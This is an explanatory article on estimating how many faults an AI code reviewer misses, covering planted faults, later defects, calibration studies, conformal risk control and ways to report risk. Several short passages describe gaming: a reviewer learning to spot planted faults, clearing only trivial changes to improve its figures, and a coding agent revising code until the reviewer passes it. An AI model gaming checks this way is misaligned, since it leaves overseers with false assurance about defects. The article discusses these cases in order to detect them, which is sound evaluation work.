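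Even a small difference in a judge's accuracy between two systems matters when a company compares them. In a worked example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a new system is 2 points better than the old one but appears a quarter of a point worse, because the AI judge recognises its good answers 3 points less often. The same could happen to a company that measured its checkers on human-written code and then used the result for AI-written code, especially since Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's reviewer caught fewer known bugs in Codex's code.

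### Planted faults and later defects

Re-examining 300 changes takes weeks, and the vendor may update the model in the meantime. Planted faults can give an earlier warning. Each week, the company could copy 25 real changes, put one known fault in each copy, and send the copies through the normal review. The copies must be blocked from merging so that the planted faults can't enter the codebase. If the reviewer misses 36 of 100 planted faults over four weeks, its miss rate on such faults is between about 27 and 46 percent.

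*CleanScore* (2026), a method for checking whether AI models do better on the public versions of test questions, measures its own power by testing how often it detects planted advantages. A result of "no advantage found" is weak evidence if the audit would probably have missed one. In one set-up with 200 questions, the audit would have detected a planted advantage of ten points only 13 percent of the time on one benchmark and 36 percent on another. An automated auditor that clears an AI model should also report how likely it was to detect a problem.

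Testing the reviewer on harmless edits is also useful. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that a valid judge must change its verdict when a small edit matters and keep it when an edit changes nothing that matters. For the login code, one copy might only rename a variable, while another allows a sixth password guess. A reviewer that objects to both may have caught the fault only because it objects to any edit.

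The planted faults also provide a check on the sample. Suppose the reviewer cleared the 3,400 changes and correctly flagged 120 others with material faults. If it catches 64 percent of all faults, there were about 188 and it missed about 68. That matches the uncorrected estimate from the sample only because these figures are invented. If the planted faults gave an estimate of 20 misses and the sample gave 68, the planted faults were probably too easy.

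Later defects are the slowest evidence to arrive, but most of it comes from work the company has to do anyway. When a fault appears in the running service, engineers can trace it to the change that introduced it and look up the verdict. Adams and colleagues describe a similar check at Meta on an AI agent's past incidents. If 20 faults have surfaced among the 3,400 changes after three months, the total is at least 20, and if the estimate of 85 is right, most are still hidden. If 200 had surfaced, the company would know that its re-examination had missed many.

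Vendors may tune their reviewers to whatever measure customers publish. A reviewer could learn to recognise planted faults, but this is harder to exploit when engineers check a random sample of real changes, because the vendor can't predict which changes they will pick and the reviewer can't detect them. A reviewer could also improve the figure for its clean verdicts by clearing only trivial changes and flagging everything else. Publishing the share of changes it clears and its false-alarm rate would expose this.

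A new model is a more common problem than a dishonest vendor, and it can make the risk figure obsolete immediately. When Reviewer 3.3 arrives, the company should write in the statement that it has no figure for 3.3 yet, even if 3.3 is probably better. It can test 3.3 right away on changes where engineers already know the answer, including the 300 from the sample and the 120 that the old version correctly flagged. That test would reveal a serious decline, but only a fresh sample can show what 3.3 misses.

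### Can the reviewer state its own risk?

A reviewer that attaches a confidence of 0.9 to its verdict appears to state the remaining risk directly. Its confidence is *calibrated* if verdicts given at 0.9 are right 90 percent of the time.

Suppose a reviewer gives 100 verdicts. It states 95 percent confidence in 60 of them, and 54 of those (90 percent) are right. It states 75 percent confidence in the other 40, and 24 (60 percent) are right. The usual measure, *expected calibration error*, averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of verdicts in each group:

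$$0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.09$$

Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, use two other measures. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, where a right verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The score was about 0.16, and lower is better. *False Trust*, the share of all verdicts that are wrong despite a confidence of at least 80 percent, was 6 percent.

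The confidence score on a clean verdict needs to be lower for faulty changes than for sound ones, so that the owner can decide which to check. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. If 98 percent of cleared changes are sound, a reviewer that attaches "98 percent" to every clean verdict is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the owner choose.

On both counts, the results for language models are mostly poor. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' confidence averaged 88 percent, but only 79 percent of their answers were right. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. When asked to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they put their chance of being right at 34.2 percent, while the real chance was 9.6 percent.

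*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to code review. Agents built on three models attempted 100 difficult programming tasks, and a second agent built on the same model then judged whether each patch worked.

| Model | Average stated chance of success | Patches that worked | How often a working patch outscored a failed one |
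|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

The last column compares a randomly chosen working patch with a randomly chosen failed one, and guessing would score 50 percent, so the stated confidence hardly distinguished good patches from bad ones. OpenAI's guide recommends GPT-5.2-Codex for code review, with a prompt that asks for this kind of score. The tasks were unusually hard, and newer models may do better. On routine changes, the same reviewer might be underconfident, since 0.9 is too low if 97.5 percent of cleared changes are sound.

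Telling the second agent to look for bugs made it less overconfident. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85 percent chance of working. A reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still drop the new field and gave the fix 25 percent, and the patch failed. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt lowered confidence about equally for good and bad patches. It reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30, while rescaling, which replaces each score with the success rate observed at that score, reduced it to 0.01. Rescaling doesn't identify which patches are bad, so it mostly just brings the reviewer's confidence into line with the overall success rate of about a third.

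Siddiq and colleagues asked three other models how sure they were that their own code was secure. The models were generally overconfident, and their calibration was worse in realistic projects than in self-contained exercises. *PRAIB* (2026) found that AI reviewers of scientific papers stated more confidence, on average, than the typical human reviewer with every model and prompt tested. Showing that this is overconfidence, as the paper calls it, would also require measuring how often the AI and human reviewers were right.

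Outside code, prompting can improve an AI judge's calibration. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) told AI judges that they had been overconfident in the past and asked them to argue both sides before deciding. This cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error from 8.9 to 3.8 percent when it judged whether texts were faithful to their sources. Newer models kept their accuracy with the longer prompt, but models from before 2025 lost some, so a prompt that works for one generation may fail for another. Hsiao did not test coding tasks.

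Some companies measure a model's confidence by the probabilities it assigns to its next words instead of asking it for a number. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found that when the model answers in a fixed format, these probabilities can exceed 99.9 percent almost regardless of the case. For three Qwen models, they tended to be higher on wrong verdicts than on right ones. The model's written reasoning gave a better signal, for example when it was checked for whether individual steps supported the verdict.

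*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that rescaling confidence scores the same way for all cases is unreliable in code repair. Scoring individual edits and adjusting for different kinds of case improves calibration. A company could use such scores to decide which cleared changes to re-examine first, but it shouldn't report them as the remaining risk until it has compared them with outcomes on its own code.

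### Setting the threshold to meet a target

*Conformal risk control* is a statistical method that uses a reviewer's scores without assuming they are calibrated. The company finds a cut-off that would have kept errors below a target on a set of changes that engineers have already labelled. The reviewer then clears only changes on the safe side of the cut-off.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives the numbers for an AI that can either submit an answer or withhold it. Applied to code, suppose the company has 300 labelled changes and wants the expected share of future changes that are both faulty and cleared to be at most 6.5 percent. It would choose a cut-off that clears at most 18 faulty changes among the 300. The expected share is then at most 19/301, or 6.3 percent, where the extra 1 in each number accounts for the next, unlabelled change. For a target of 2 percent, the cut-off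 could clear at most five faulty changes.

This guarantee is an average over many possible samples and future changes, so it gives no limit on the risk from the login change in particular. The 6.3 percent is also a share of all changes, so if the reviewer clears only half of them, as many as 12.6 percent of its clean verdicts could be wrong on average.

A company may also find that its target error rate requires a lot of human review. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives the minimum. If 10 percent of changes are faulty and the company wants at most 2 percent of clean verdicts to be wrong, it has to send at least 8.2 percent of changes to people, even if the AI reviewer ranks every faulty change as riskier than every sound one. If the ranking is less accurate, people have to review more changes.

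The main assumption is that future changes resemble the labelled ones as closely as if they had all been shuffled together. A new coding model would break this assumption, and so would an agent that keeps revising its code until the reviewer passes it. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, cut-offs set on one dataset and applied to another exceeded the target error rate in 14 of 16 cases. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests monitoring recent data for drift and recalculating the cut-off when drift appears. Recalculating takes little compute, but the company still has to pay engineers to label recent changes.

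### One number, a range, a grade or no answer

Suppose one of the six faults that the engineers found was critical, because it let strangers log in, and the other five were less serious. The company could report the same evidence in several ways:

| Format | What the reader sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | 2.5% of cleared changes have a material fault | Hides how little evidence there is |
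| Range | 0.9% to 5.4% | Readers may treat the ends as firm limits |
| Grade | C, meaning that the upper end is between 5% and 10% | A tiny change in the data can change the grade |
| By severity | Critical 0.4%, other material faults 2.1% | Each figure rests on fewer cases |
| No conclusion | "Too few login changes to estimate" | A vendor can use it to avoid bad news |

A single number is easy to remember, and "about 1 in 40" is good enough for the first line of a verdict. "2.53 percent" would be false precision. The range shows more of the uncertainty, but it covers only sampling error, not the chance that the engineers' catch rate is really 60 percent or that next month's code will be harder. Printing the raw counts, six faults in 300 changes, helps a careful reader notice how much the estimate depends on a few cases.

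Separate figures for each severity matter most to the owner, who can tolerate a misplaced button but not a fault that lets strangers into his users' accounts, but they are also the least certain. After the correction for missed faults, finding one critical fault in a sample of 300 changes is consistent with one to about 78 critical faults among all 3,400. If that range is too wide to act on, the company should sample more of its critical code.

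Grades suit automatic rules. A company could decide in advance that an AI approval is enough to merge grade A code, where the upper end of the range is below 1 percent, and that a person must review code with any lower grade. The levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI companies instead grade how thorough the audit is. A verdict could include both grades, but it should never combine them into one, because a thorough review of dangerous code could then get the same letter as a quick look at harmless code.

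Sometimes the right report is that there is no answer, because the review failed or the sample was too small. The GitHub version of OpenAI's guide accepts only "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect" as a verdict, so a model that can't tell has to pick one and perhaps lower its confidence score. The GitLab version accepts any text. If the output file is missing, the GitHub script skips the comments without raising an error, while the GitLab script stops with one. A company that uses the GitHub version could make its script stop too. It could also add "unable to decide" to the permitted verdicts with one more line in the format and a few more words in the prompt.
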